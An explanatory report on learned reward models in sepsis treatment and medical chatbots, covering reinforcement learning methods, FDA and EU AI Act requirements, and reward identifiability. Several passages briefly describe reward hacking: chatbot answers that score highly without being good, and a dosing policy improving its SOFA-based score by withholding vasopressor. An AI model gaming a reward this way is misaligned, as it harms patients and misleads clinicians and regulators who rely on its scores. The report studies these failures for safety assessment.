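# Explaining and verifying learned reward models in healthcare and other safety-critical decisions

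## What a learned reward model is and what has to be checked

A learned reward model is a function, fitted to data about human behaviour or human judgments, that gives a numerical score to a situation, an action or an answer. Developers then train a second system to get the highest score it can. That system may recommend drug doses, answer patients' questions, steer a car or run an industrial process. The method is attractive because people often recognise a good result more easily than they can write a formula for one. It also makes safety harder to judge, because any error in the learned score becomes part of what the second system is trained to achieve, and a doctor who sees only the final recommendation cannot see the error.

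Much of the clinical research concerns sepsis, a life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's faulty response to an infection. Doctors give intravenous fluids to maintain blood pressure. If fluids alone aren't enough, the patient is in septic shock, and doctors add vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. More than 40% of patients with septic shock die in hospital, and specialists still disagree about the right balance of fluids and vasopressors, as *Artificial intelligence in health care* explains.

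### Dosing as a sequence of decisions

Reinforcement learning trains a system to make a series of decisions, each of which changes the situation for the next. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, 2017) models sepsis treatment as such a series, using the records of 17,898 patients from MIMIC-III, a freely accessible intensive-care database. The paper divides each record into four-hour windows. The state is a set of 48 numbers that describe the patient in one window, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory values. The action is the treatment in that window, which combines one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor, giving 25 possible actions. Level 0 means no drug, and the other four levels are quartiles of the doses that doctors gave. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one patient's stay. A policy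 is a rule that takes a state and returns an action.

The records run from 24 hours before the diagnosis to 48 hours after it, so a trajectory has at most 18 four-hour windows. With 25 choices in each window, there are about $10^{25}$ possible dose sequences, and any database holds only a tiny fraction of them. The four-hour window is a convention. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2026) compared windows of one, two, four and eight hours and got the best overall results with one and two.

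After each action the system receives a reward, a number written $r_t$ for step $t$. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^T r_T$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. The AI Clinician, a sepsis system from Imperial College London, used about the simplest reward possible. According to *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021), a trajectory earned +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after the onset of sepsis and −100 if not, with $\gamma$ set to 0.99. With that discount factor, 100 points at the eighteenth step are worth about 84 at the first, so a late death is penalized nearly as heavily as an early one.

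### Why researchers learn the reward

Survival is a poor training signal, though few people would dispute it as a goal. The algorithm receives it only once, after as many as 18 dosing decisions, and has to infer which of them affected the outcome. The signal is also coarse, because it assigns +100 both to a patient who walks home and to one who leaves hospital dependent on dialysis.

The obvious repair is to add intermediate scores. Raghu and colleagues kept a final reward of +15 for survival and −15 for death, and in between they used two signs of the patient's condition. One was the SOFA score, which adds up the failure of several organs. The other was lactate, a substance in the blood that rises when tissues lack oxygen. For each window the reward was

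$$r = -0.125 \times \Delta\text{SOFA} - 2 \times \tanh(\Delta\text{lactate})$$

with a further penalty of 0.025 if the SOFA score stayed the same above zero. The tanh function flattens large changes, so the lactate term never goes beyond 2 in either direction. The researchers settled on these constants after trying several, and the reason they give is numerical: they did not want the intermediate rewards to swamp the final one. But the constants also fix a medical exchange rate. A one-unit rise in lactate costs about 1.52 points, as much as a 12-point rise in a SOFA score that only runs from 0 to 24. It is hard to imagine an intensive-care doctor choosing that number on purpose.

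Another defect of SOFA as a reward is that its cardiovascular part depends on the vasopressor dose, as *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. A policy can therefore improve that part of the score by giving less of the drug, whether or not the patient is any better. In *Reward the Reward Designer*, Basu, Romero-Soriano and Precup argue that reward design is the bottleneck for clinical use, since medicine has no natural reward signal like those in games.

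### Two routes to a learned reward

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from what clinicians did. It assumes that the doctors in the records acted more or less optimally for some hidden reward, and it searches for that reward. In the Bayesian version that Riachi and colleagues describe, the probability of the recorded decisions under a candidate reward $R$ is

$$P(\text{records} \mid R) \propto \exp\Big(\alpha \sum_i Q^*(s_i, a_i; R)\Big)$$

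Here $Q^*$ is the highest total reward achievable after taking action $a_i$ in state $s_i$ if $R$ is the true reward, and $\alpha$ sets how reliably doctors are assumed to pick the best action. The algorithm proposes a reward, computes the best policy for it, calculates how probable the doctors' choices are under that reward, accepts or rejects the proposal, and repeats. One group used this method to infer seven weights for decisions about sedation and taking patients off ventilators.

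The assumption that doctors are near-optimal is the weak point, because clinicians differ in skill and hospitals differ in their protocols. It is also odd to treat current practice as optimal when the aim is to improve on it. Riachi and colleagues consider keeping only the patients who did well, but that would discard many severe cases, where help is most needed. Even with perfect doctors, several different rewards can fit the same behaviour.

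Preference learning starts from comparisons instead. Somebody judges which of two trajectories went better, and the algorithm looks for a reward that fits these judgments. Such judgments are expensive to collect from doctors. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a language model to grade intensive-care stays from their discharge summaries, on a scale from 1 (death after a rapid or potentially preventable decline) to 5 (survival with a good recovery). A stay with a higher grade is treated as preferred to one with a lower grade. The final dataset held 25,370 stays, and three clinicians independently graded 150 of the summaries to check the language model's grades.

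The usual link between rewards and preferences is the Bradley-Terry model. If $R(A)$ and $R(B)$ are the total rewards of two trajectories, the probability that a judge prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

Suppose stay A has a total reward of 3.2 and stay B has 2.2. The difference is 1, and the formula gives a 73% chance that the judge prefers A. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward function to make the recorded preferences probable. If the judge preferred A, the penalty for this pair is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the judge preferred B, the penalty is 1.31, and the algorithm moves the two scores towards each other.

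Real systems add steps to this model that can change what the rewards mean. Tan and colleagues give more weight to pairs with a large gap in grades and require a wider gap in reward for them, so a difference of 1 in their model no longer stands for exactly 73%. They then pass the reward for each four-hour step through a tanh function to keep it between −1 and 1. This preserves the ranking of single steps but may not preserve the ranking of whole stays. For example, a stay with raw rewards of 3 and 0, measured in units of the scaling constant, has a higher total than a stay with 1 and 1 (3 against 2). After the tanh step, the totals are about 1.0 and 1.5, so the second stay ranks higher. An assessor should therefore test the fully processed reward used to train the policy.

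Preferences can also be about single decisions. *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (Sukovic and Radanovic, 2024) applied the Bradley-Terry model to pairs of competing doses for the same septic patient.

Developers of language models use the same mathematics in reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same question, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the language model to produce answers that score well. A medical chatbot trained this way shares its basic design with a sepsis dosing system, but the two pose different problems for an assessor. The dosing system has 25 possible doses, so an assessor can list the score of each one for a given patient. Nobody can list every possible answer to a medical question, which leaves more room for reward hacking, where answers score highly without being good.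 However, the dosing system's actions change the patient, so an error at one step affects every later step.

### Reward, policy and recommendation

In both kinds of system, the reward model, the policy and each recommendation are separate. The reward model assigns scores. The policy is trained on those scores and, in sepsis, on past patient records. A recommendation is one output of the policy, such as fluid level 3 and vasopressor level 1 for a particular patient at a particular time. Even a complete explanation of one of these can reveal very little about the others.

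The sepsis reward of Raghu and colleagues is a good example, even though they wrote it by hand. Anyone can read the whole formula, and it plainly penalises worsening organ failure. Yet the trained policy recommended lower doses for the most severely ill patients. Raghu and colleagues attributed this to the small number of such patients in the data and warned that relying on the policy for them might be unwise. Riachi and colleagues relay a different explanation: doctors had treated nearly all the sickest patients aggressively, those patients scored badly anyway, and the records contained no cases from which the algorithm could learn what happens without treatment. On both accounts the problem is in the data, so studying the formula would not reveal it. Explaining a single dose would also leave gaps. Even if the bedside screen correctly reports that low blood pressure was the main reason for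 one dose, the doctor still does not know how the reward weighs lactate against organ failure, or what the policy would recommend for another patient.

In Sukovic and Radanovic's system, two programs each select up to three facts about the patient to support one of two competing doses. A model of a human judge then decides which dose has the better support, using only those facts. Because the programs are separate networks from the policy that picks the dose, a convincing case for a dose isn't evidence of how the policy chose it.

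Clinicians mostly see individual recommendations. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a study that tested sepsis recommendations on clinicians in a simulated ward, describes a "mysterious oracle dilemma" in which the advice may be better than normal practice on average but wrong in some cases, and the doctor gets no context to tell whether the current case is one of them.

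### Explanation, transparency, verification, validation and monitoring

An explanation is an account of why a model gave a particular score or recommendation, or of how it behaves overall. It is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model computes. An unfaithful explanation is dangerous because a doctor may still find it plausible.

Transparency means disclosing what a system is for, how its developers built and tested it, and where it fails. A company can disclose all of this about a network whose individual outputs nobody can explain, or show an explanation with every output while keeping its test results secret. People often use "transparency" and "explainability" interchangeably. For example, *Reinforcement Learning and Its Clinical Applications Within Healthcare* (Frommeyer, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) lists a lack of transparency among the barriers to clinical use, partly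 meaning that clinicians cannot tell which inputs and which reward the advice is based on.

Verification checks whether a system meets a stated specification. For example, a specification might require that a dosing policy never raise the vasopressor by more than one level at a time. This rule is precise enough that an engineer can prove some policies follow it. Validation checks whether the system does what patients and clinicians need in the setting where they will use it. A policy can follow every written rule and still fail validation because the rules omit one of those needs.

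*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* reports a simulated trial of policies trained on records divided into equal time steps. The policies adapted poorly when the time between decisions varied, as it does on a real ward. Standard tests on past records could not detect this weakness because those records had been divided the same way.

Monitoring continues the checks after release, when the patients, treatments or software may change. Makers of medical devices have a legal duty to do part of this monitoring.

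### How far clinical reinforcement learning has come

Most of the work is still research on old records. Frommeyer and colleagues' review of treatment planning included 46 studies from 2014 to 2024, and the number per year rose sharply after 2020. Intensive-care AI in general is still mostly in development or validation, according to *From Protocols to Phenotypes*.

Researchers reported lower mortality among patients whose doctors happened to give the doses the AI Clinician would have recommended. *Precision medicine in sepsis* argues that this does not show that following the system improves outcomes, because patients whose doses differ from the recommendation may be unusual or harder to treat. The same doubt applies to VentPilot, a system from October 2026 that recommends ventilator settings and draws on the preferences of intensive-care doctors. Patients whose care resembled its advice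 had 5.0 more ventilator-free days in a Korean group of 283 and 3.1 more in an American group of 1,011. Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026) stresses that no patient was treated under the system's guidance.

The reinforcement-learning study OVISS favoured starting vasopressin, a second-line vasopressor, earlier than doctors usually do, at a median norepinephrine dose of about 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute instead of 0.37 (*Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*). *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, found the apparent mortality benefit larger than expected from earlier trials and advised caution. In November 2026, *Septischer Schock* in Deutsches Ärzteblatt reported that earlier vasopressin does not lower mortality. OVISS could still be right, because its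 policy picks the starting time for each patient rather than starting earlier for everyone, but the evidence for it is weaker than it appeared from the patient records.

Some systems have reached patients, in settings where a mistake does less harm. The pilot study *Reinforcement Learning–Based Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Postprostatectomy Incontinence* used reinforcement learning to adjust pelvic-floor exercises after prostate surgery. The system earned rewards for completed exercises, steady adherence and the avoidance of abrupt changes. The reward left out reductions in leakage because they come late and vary between patients, and clinical outcomes were evaluated separately afterwards.

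## What medical regulators require

A developer who wants a reward-trained system to advise on treatment first has to find out whether the law counts it as a medical device. In the United States, this depends partly on explanation, because some software is exempt from device regulation if a clinician can check the basis of its advice. The European Union has no such exemption, and from August 2028 it will impose AI-specific duties on top of ordinary device law. Both sets of rules cover data, testing and information for users in detail but contain very little about the training objective.

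### Advice that a clinician can check

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including software. In December 2016 Congress narrowed the legal definition of a device through the 21st Century Cures Act. Two FDA officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, list the four criteria that decision-support software must meet to fall outside it:

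1. The software does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that measures the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health care professional with recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for those recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about an individual patient.

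The agency interprets these criteria in its final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026). Unlike the statute, the guidance does not bind developers, but a developer who departs from it should expect to defend the choice.

For the fourth criterion, the independent-review test, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling identify the intended users and patients and list the required inputs, including how to obtain them and the quality they must meet. It should also describe in plain language the general method, the data the method is based on and the results of validation studies. With each recommendation, the clinician should see the relevant patient information, including any missing or unexpected values.

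In one of the agency's examples, a program reads a patient's record after an annual mammogram and lists follow-up options. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites and published a summary of its performance, and the doctor has plenty of time to think. The agency still counts the program as a device because the doctor cannot tell which information from the record it uses, whether the development and validation data were independent, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

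Some developers may need to run usability tests, but the guidance does not require any developer to test faithfulness, that is, to show that the variables on the screen are the ones that drove the model's output.

### Why sepsis dosing falls outside the exemption

Urgency alone would probably lead the FDA to treat a sepsis dosing system as a device. The agency holds that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision cannot meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. It also cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, which gets worse under time pressure. Its examples of devices include software that raises an alarm for sepsis and software that predicts cardiovascular events in the next 24 hours. Software that predicts cardiovascular risk without such a short time window can fall outside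 the agency's oversight.

Doses that change every four hours in septic shock seem time-critical, like the alarm. Nobody can be certain, because the FDA has never defined "time-critical", as the law firm Covington points out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The National Law Review warns that the term could cover many health care settings. The 2026 revision moved urgency from the third criterion to the fourth, but Covington thinks this left the overall approach unchanged.

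The form of the advice is another obstacle. The FDA considers that a specific treatment output, such as a recommendation of fluid level 3 with vasopressor level 1, fails the third criterion. The agency does not intend to enforce the rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, but this policy is of little use here because specialists disagree about the right balance of fluids and vasopressors.

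A developer could instead show a ranked list of doses, which the third criterion allows. One of the agency's examples of exempt software closely resembles the sepsis system. It reads a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and recommends several options for intravenous fluids. Software that advises on fluids may therefore be exempt or not, depending on how urgent the advice is and how many options the screen shows.

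Software's inputs can also make it a device. The agency treats a single blood pressure reading as medical information but a series of readings from a monitor as a pattern, and software that analyses patterns is a device. It applies this rule even to hourly heart rate and oxygen readings taken from the patient's record. A system that condenses intensive-care monitoring into four-hour windows would probably fail the first criterion for the same reason.

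Better explanations would therefore not exempt the sepsis system. They matter more for slower decisions, such as ranking drugs for a chronic illness. Software that gives recommendations to patients or their carers also cannot qualify for the exemption, such as a medical chatbot that advises the public on treatment.

### What a US application should contain

The maker of a device usually needs FDA clearance or approval before selling it. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) gives the agency's recommendations on what to submit for AI products, and was still a draft in July 2026. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on its "B-list", the documents that the agency's device centre publishes if resources permit. That fiscal year ended in September. The draft has no legal force of its own, but it is a good indication of what reviewers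 will want.

In the draft, the FDA uses "validation" to mean objective evidence that a product consistently fulfils the requirements of a specific intended use. Machine-learning researchers often use the word for tuning a model or choosing between versions, which the FDA treats as part of development. If a paper on sepsis dosing reports that a policy did best on a "validation set", and the researchers used that set to pick the policy, the result is development evidence in the FDA's terms.

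Reviewers also want to know whether the test data are independent of the training data, for example by coming from completely different clinical sites, and whether the developers had access to the test data. This is a problem for much of the sepsis literature. MIMIC-III, the database that Raghu and colleagues used, comes from a single hospital in Boston. Holding out a random fifth of its patients would test a policy on new patients, but under the same hospital's treatment and record-keeping practices.

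The draft also covers the reference standard, the best available truth about each patient, against which a developer trains or tests a model. The FDA wants to know how the developer established this standard, how uncertain it is and what happens in unclear cases. If clinicians supplied the judgments, the developer should provide the grading protocol and state what information the clinicians saw. These requests also fit preference learning. For the reward that Tan and colleagues trained on graded discharge summaries, a reviewer would want the grading instructions, the reasons for using a language model as the grader, and the results of the clinicians' check on 150 summaries.

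The fit is worse for treatment decisions. The agency's examples of clinical tasks are classifying a disease, outlining a structure in an image, and detecting or locating an abnormality. In each, an expert can try to establish the patient's true condition. A patient's record doesn't show which vasopressor dose would have been correct at a given time, because it shows the result of only the dose that was given. A developer can therefore meet all the recommendations on grading and still have no reference standard for the policy's task.

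In the draft, the FDA treats opacity as a risk to manage and does not forbid models that nobody can interpret. It notes that users may not understand the logic behind an output, or may not realise that a device performs differently in different types of disease. Developers should include such risks in their risk management file and explain how they control them, for instance through labelling or screen design. Separate final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers how to get planned changes authorised in advance.

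From January 2025, a separate federal rule on health record software required developers of certified record systems to let users see 31 items of information about any predictive tool the developers supplied. The items included the intended use, the training population, external validation and measures of fairness, but not the training objective. In December 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services proposed removing this requirement as part of a deregulation programme, so hospitals cannot count on this information remaining available.

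### The 2026 discussion paper on generative AI

Regulators find a chatbot's free-form answers harder to test than a fixed set of doses. On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a non-binding discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, to collect opinions on the problem. The FDA states that the paper proposes no change of policy and does not address whether its approaches would need new legal powers.

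*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes a risk scheme with two axes. The first is what the software does, in four levels: it informs without directing, directs someone else's action, acts under a professional's supervision, or acts fully autonomously. The second is how serious the consequences of relying on a wrong output would be. A chatbot that summarises a guideline on sepsis would be low on the first axis. One that tells a nurse to raise the vasopressor dose would be one level higher on the first axis and near the top of the second. Software for patients may need stricter controls at the same level, because patients are less able to recognise errors, according to *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

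Approval would rest on an assessment of competency, loosely modelled on the training and licensing of doctors. The developer would first run benchmarks, which are reusable tests of clinical knowledge, analytic ability and safe behaviour. Clinical confirmation would follow, because benchmarks can miss problems with users, workflow or particular patients. Lenz lists several forms it could take:

- a retrospective evaluation on real patients' data
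- a "shadow" deployment, in which the system runs without affecting care
- conversations with standardised patients
- review of the outputs by clinicians
- a prospective study

Lenz doubts that the new vocabulary helps, since benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation. Her more basic objection is that a developer should derive a test's pass mark from the product's design requirements, but the paper does not discuss how to write them for a system whose outputs vary. For a reward-trained system, the obvious design requirement is a written statement of what the reward should measure, made before anyone fits the reward to data. Without that statement, a developer can take whatever the model learned as the standard and then report that the model meets it. A chatbot trained to please human graders may also do well on a benchmark marked by similar graders,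 even if its advice is unsound.

The agency received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to *GenAI*, a report from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported the two axes but asked for refinements, and it warned that a badly calibrated scheme could delay patients' access to useful tools. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing health care providers want developers to bear responsibility for safety and performance, because they argue that developers are best placed to evaluate the tools. This is clearly true of a learned reward, since a hospital can audit the advice it receives, but only the developer has the preference data, the fitted reward and the versions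 it rejected.

### How EU device law and the AI Act fit together

In Europe, a sepsis dosing system already falls under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017. Software that informs treatment decisions belongs at least to class IIa, and to class III, the highest, if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. A vasopressor dosing error could cause either. An independent assessor, called a notified body, must examine any such product in class IIa or above. The regulation requires risk management, verification, validation and a clinical evaluation, but has no requirements specific to AI.

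The EU AI Act of 2024 classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires a notified body to assess it. The sepsis system meets both conditions, so the Act applies to it in addition to device law. The manufacturer can still cover both laws with one set of technical documentation and one assessment.

Amendments in July 2026 postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties. As Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains, the duties take effect on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for products under sector laws such as the device regulation. Until then, most of what the maker of a sepsis system has to prove is set by device law alone.

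The amendments also narrowed the meaning of "safety component". According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, an AI function that only helps the user or makes a product run better does not by itself trigger high-risk duties, if its failure would not endanger anyone's health or safety. This could exempt a program that schedules maintenance for infusion pumps, but it does not exempt dosing software, which is itself the device.

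Orrick describes two further changes meant to reduce duplication. The European Commission may limit the AI Act's duties where a sector law has equivalent requirements for AI, and it must ask the standards bodies for unified standards that cover both laws. The Commission can make little use of the first change so far, because the device regulation has no equivalent AI requirements. The legislators went further for machinery, leaving AI safety mostly to machinery law. In December 2025 the Commission proposed the same treatment for medical devices in a separate revision of device law. If that proposal becomes law, the duties below would apply to a sepsis system only through device rules.

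### The AI Act's duties, applied to a learned reward

Article 9 requires a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and must test the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance. Published failures make some risks easy to foresee. Raghu and colleagues reported that their policy gave lower doses to the most severely ill patients, so developers of similar systems can foresee the same result. They can also foresee that a policy rewarded for improving the SOFA score may do so by giving less vasopressor.

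Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for the deployer, here the hospital, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy, its limitations, the circumstances that may lead to risks and, "where applicable", its ability to provide information that helps explain its output. Because of the words "where applicable", a provider whose system offers no explanations could claim that it has nothing to describe under that item, although it would still have to make the output interpretable by some other means.

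Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively, which includes understanding its capacities and limits, staying aware of automation bias, interpreting its output correctly, and being able to disregard or override it. In the United States, a lack of time to review the advice brings the software under regulation, whereas in Europe the software is regulated anyway and the provider must design it so that oversight works in the time available. The sepsis system would therefore need to give doctors a way to tell when to override it, as well as an override button.

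Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Accuracy is hard to define for a dosing policy. Agreement with doctors is easy to measure, but a policy that improves on current practice must sometimes depart from their decisions. The security duties include protection against data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data. For a preference-based reward, this means controlling who can alter the comparisons. Developers of systems that keep learning after release must also guard against feedback loops. If doctors followed the sepsis system's advice for a year and the developer then used inverse reinforcement learning on that year's records, the new reward would partly reflect the old system's preferences but would appear to reflect only clinical judgment.

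Article 86 gives people the right to a clear and meaningful explanation from the deployer of the AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and the person must consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers only the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which include those used to triage emergency patients, decide eligibility for public health care and price health insurance. Medical devices are classed as high-risk by a different route, so a patient whose doctor followed a bad dose recommendation has no right to an explanation under Article 86. European data protection law has its own right to information about automated decisions, but it mainly concerns decisions with no meaningful human involvement, which excludes most advice to a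 doctor.

### The United Kingdom

Great Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical AI under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, while Northern Ireland follows EU device rules. In June 2024 the MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada jointly published transparency principles for machine-learning devices. These call for clear communication about a device's intended use, development and performance, and about its logic when available. A device whose logic nobody can state may therefore still comply. The MHRA also runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which developers and the regulator work through difficult products together. In September 2025 it launched a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in health care.

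### Where the rules reach the training objective

The most direct requirement is in Annex IV of the AI Act, which lists what providers of high-risk systems must include in the technical documentation required by Article 11. The list includes the main design choices, with their rationale and assumptions, and "what the system is designed to optimise for", which for a reward-trained system is the reward. The provider must therefore describe and justify the reward, although the Act sets no standard for a good one. The documentation is for notified bodies and authorities. Article 13 does not require this item in the instructions for hospitals, so the doctors who use the system may never see it.

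The US FDA makes a similar request in its draft guidance. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), it wants applicants to describe the loss functions they used to design and optimise the model. A loss function is the quantity that training makes as small as possible. For a reward-trained system, an applicant could describe the loss function correctly and reveal almost nothing about the system's medical priorities. The loss for a Bradley-Terry reward model has the same formula whether the judges cared about survival, comfort or short hospital stays. The policy has its own loss, commonly the squared gap between a predicted and a target total reward, and its formula would also be the same if Raghu and colleagues had set their lactate weight at 0.2 instead of 2. The medical priorities are in the fitted reward and its constants, so an applicant should submit those as well.

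The independent-review test arguably also requires developers to describe the reward. One of the FDA's examples of exempt software produces a ranked list of chemotherapy drugs, and the agency expects the doctor to receive the basis of the ranking along with the list. A reward-trained system ranks treatments by their expected total reward, so the basis would seem to include a description of the reward. The FDA does not say this explicitly, and a developer might argue that naming the most influential patient variables is enough.

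### Questions for the evidence

Taken together, the binding duties and the non-binding recommendations lead to these questions about a learned reward:

1. What should the reward measure, for which patients, and who decided this before training began?
2. What does the final reward compute, including every weight and processing step?
3. Whose behaviour or judgments did it learn from, what information did those people have, and how often did they disagree?
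4. Would another reward fit the same data equally well and lead to different treatment?
5. In which situations, and for which groups of patients, can a high reward accompany harm?
6. Does the trained policy meet thresholds fixed in advance, on data from hospitals that played no part in its development?
7. Do the explanations on the screen match what the system computes?
8. Can clinicians recognise and override bad advice in the time they have?

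## How much the data can determine about the reward

Even unlimited records of perfect clinical decisions would not single out one reward. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), which formally introduced the method, characterised all the rewards under which an observed policy is optimal. The set is large, and even includes a reward that gives every action the same score, since every policy is then equally good. To pick one reward, Ng and Russell suggested heuristics, such as choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats other policies by the widest margin. The developer then has a single reward, but it depends partly on the heuristic, and the doctors' decisions cannot confirm it.

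A reward is identifiable if enough data would distinguish it from every other reward. A lack of identifiability is harmless when all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same treatment decisions. It can cause harm when those rewards lead to the same decisions for patients in the records but different decisions for patients the system later advises on.

### Different rewards, same decisions

In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell described a way to change a reward without changing the best policy. The method, called potential shaping, starts with any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state. Each step's reward then becomes

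$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $s'$ is the next state. Over a whole stay the additions cancel. The first step adds $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$, and the second step, after discounting, subtracts the same amount. If $\Phi$ is zero once the stay ends, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, and that depends on the patient's condition at the start. Every course of treatment for that patient gains or loses the same number of points, so their ranking stays the same.

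Suppose $R$ rewards only survival and $\Phi$ is minus the SOFA score. Then $R'$ also penalises every rise in organ failure. The same policy is best under both formulas, even though they seem to express different medical priorities.

Potential shaping also provides a check on handwritten rewards. Riachi and colleagues point out that the intermediate sepsis rewards of Raghu and colleagues are not potential-based, so they can change which policy is best. For example, if lactate rises by 2 units in one window, the system loses 1.93 points on the lactate term. If lactate then falls by 1 unit in each of the next two windows, the system gains 1.52 points each time. It ends up about 1.1 points ahead, although the patient's lactate is back where it started. With a potential-based term, the same changes would earn a total of zero before discounting.

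Real doctors do not always give the same dose to similar patients, and this variation is informative. How often they choose one dose over another indicates how much better they think it is. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out what remains unknown even then. They assumed that doctors choose better actions exponentially more often, and that the developer knows the exact frequency of every choice. Every reward that fits then has the form

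$$R(s,a) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

Here $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the share of occasions on which doctors take action $a$ in state $s$, $P$ is the probability of each next state, and $\alpha$ again sets how reliably doctors pick the best action. The function $v$ can assign any number to each state, and each $v$ gives a different reward that fits the records perfectly. This is because a doctor's choice reflects the immediate reward of an action combined with the value of the condition it leads to, and the records do not separate the two.

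The AI Clinician sorted patients into 750 states and chose among 25 actions, so a reward with one value for each state and action consists of 18,750 numbers. The doctors' choice frequencies supply 24 independent numbers per state, because the 25 shares must add up to 1. That gives 18,000 in total and leaves 750 undetermined, however many patients the database contains.

### Which differences matter

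Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, compared what each kind of data leaves open with what a developer needs to know. They let the reward depend on the next state, which adds another kind of freedom. Reward can move between the possible outcomes of an action, as long as the action's average reward stays the same. They call this redistribution. Their main results assume unlimited data and a correct model of how people choose:

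| Data | What stays open | Enough to find the best policy in the same setting? |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions of doctors who always choose a best action | Any change that keeps the same actions best | Yes |
| Decisions of doctors who choose better actions exponentially more often | Potential shaping and redistribution | Yes |
| Bradley-Terry comparisons of whole stays | Potential shaping with equal potentials at the start, and steps no patient can reach | Yes |
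| Bradley-Terry comparisons of any parts of stays | Only impossible steps | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons of any parts of stays | The scale and, in some settings, almost everything except the order of single steps | No, if outcomes are uncertain |

In the Bradley-Terry model, judges who sometimes make mistakes reveal more about the reward than judges who never do. If a judge prefers one stay to another 73% of the time, we can infer the size of the gap in reward between them, but if the judge always prefers it, we can infer only the order. The order alone is not enough for decisions under uncertainty. Suppose full recovery is worth 10 points, death is worth 0, and survival on dialysis is worth either 9 or 1. The ranking of the three outcomes is the same either way. But a treatment with equal chances of full recovery and death averages 5 points, so it is worse than certain survival on dialysis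 if dialysis is worth 9 points and better if it is worth 1.

This is a concern for the graded discharge summaries of Tan and colleagues, which only rank hospital stays. The researchers required a wider reward gap between stays with very different grades, and the spacing between rewards comes largely from that requirement.

Potential shaping and redistribution do not change which treatment is best in the original setting, but they do change explanations. If a screen shows the learned reward for each four-hour window, a doctor may take a low score as a sign that the last dose was bad. A shaped version of the reward could give that window a high score and still lead to the same recommendations.

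They also matter when the system moves to new patients. Suppose a doctor can either treat low blood pressure or wait. Treatment restores normal pressure in 80% of cases, and waiting in 30%. One possible reward gives 1 point for normal pressure, so treating is worth 0.8 on average and waiting 0.3. Another gives 0.5 points for treating, whatever happens to the patient, so treating is worth 0.5 and waiting 0. The gap is 0.5 in both cases, so with $\alpha$ set to 1, both rewards predict that doctors will treat 62% of the time. No number of records from these patients can distinguish them.

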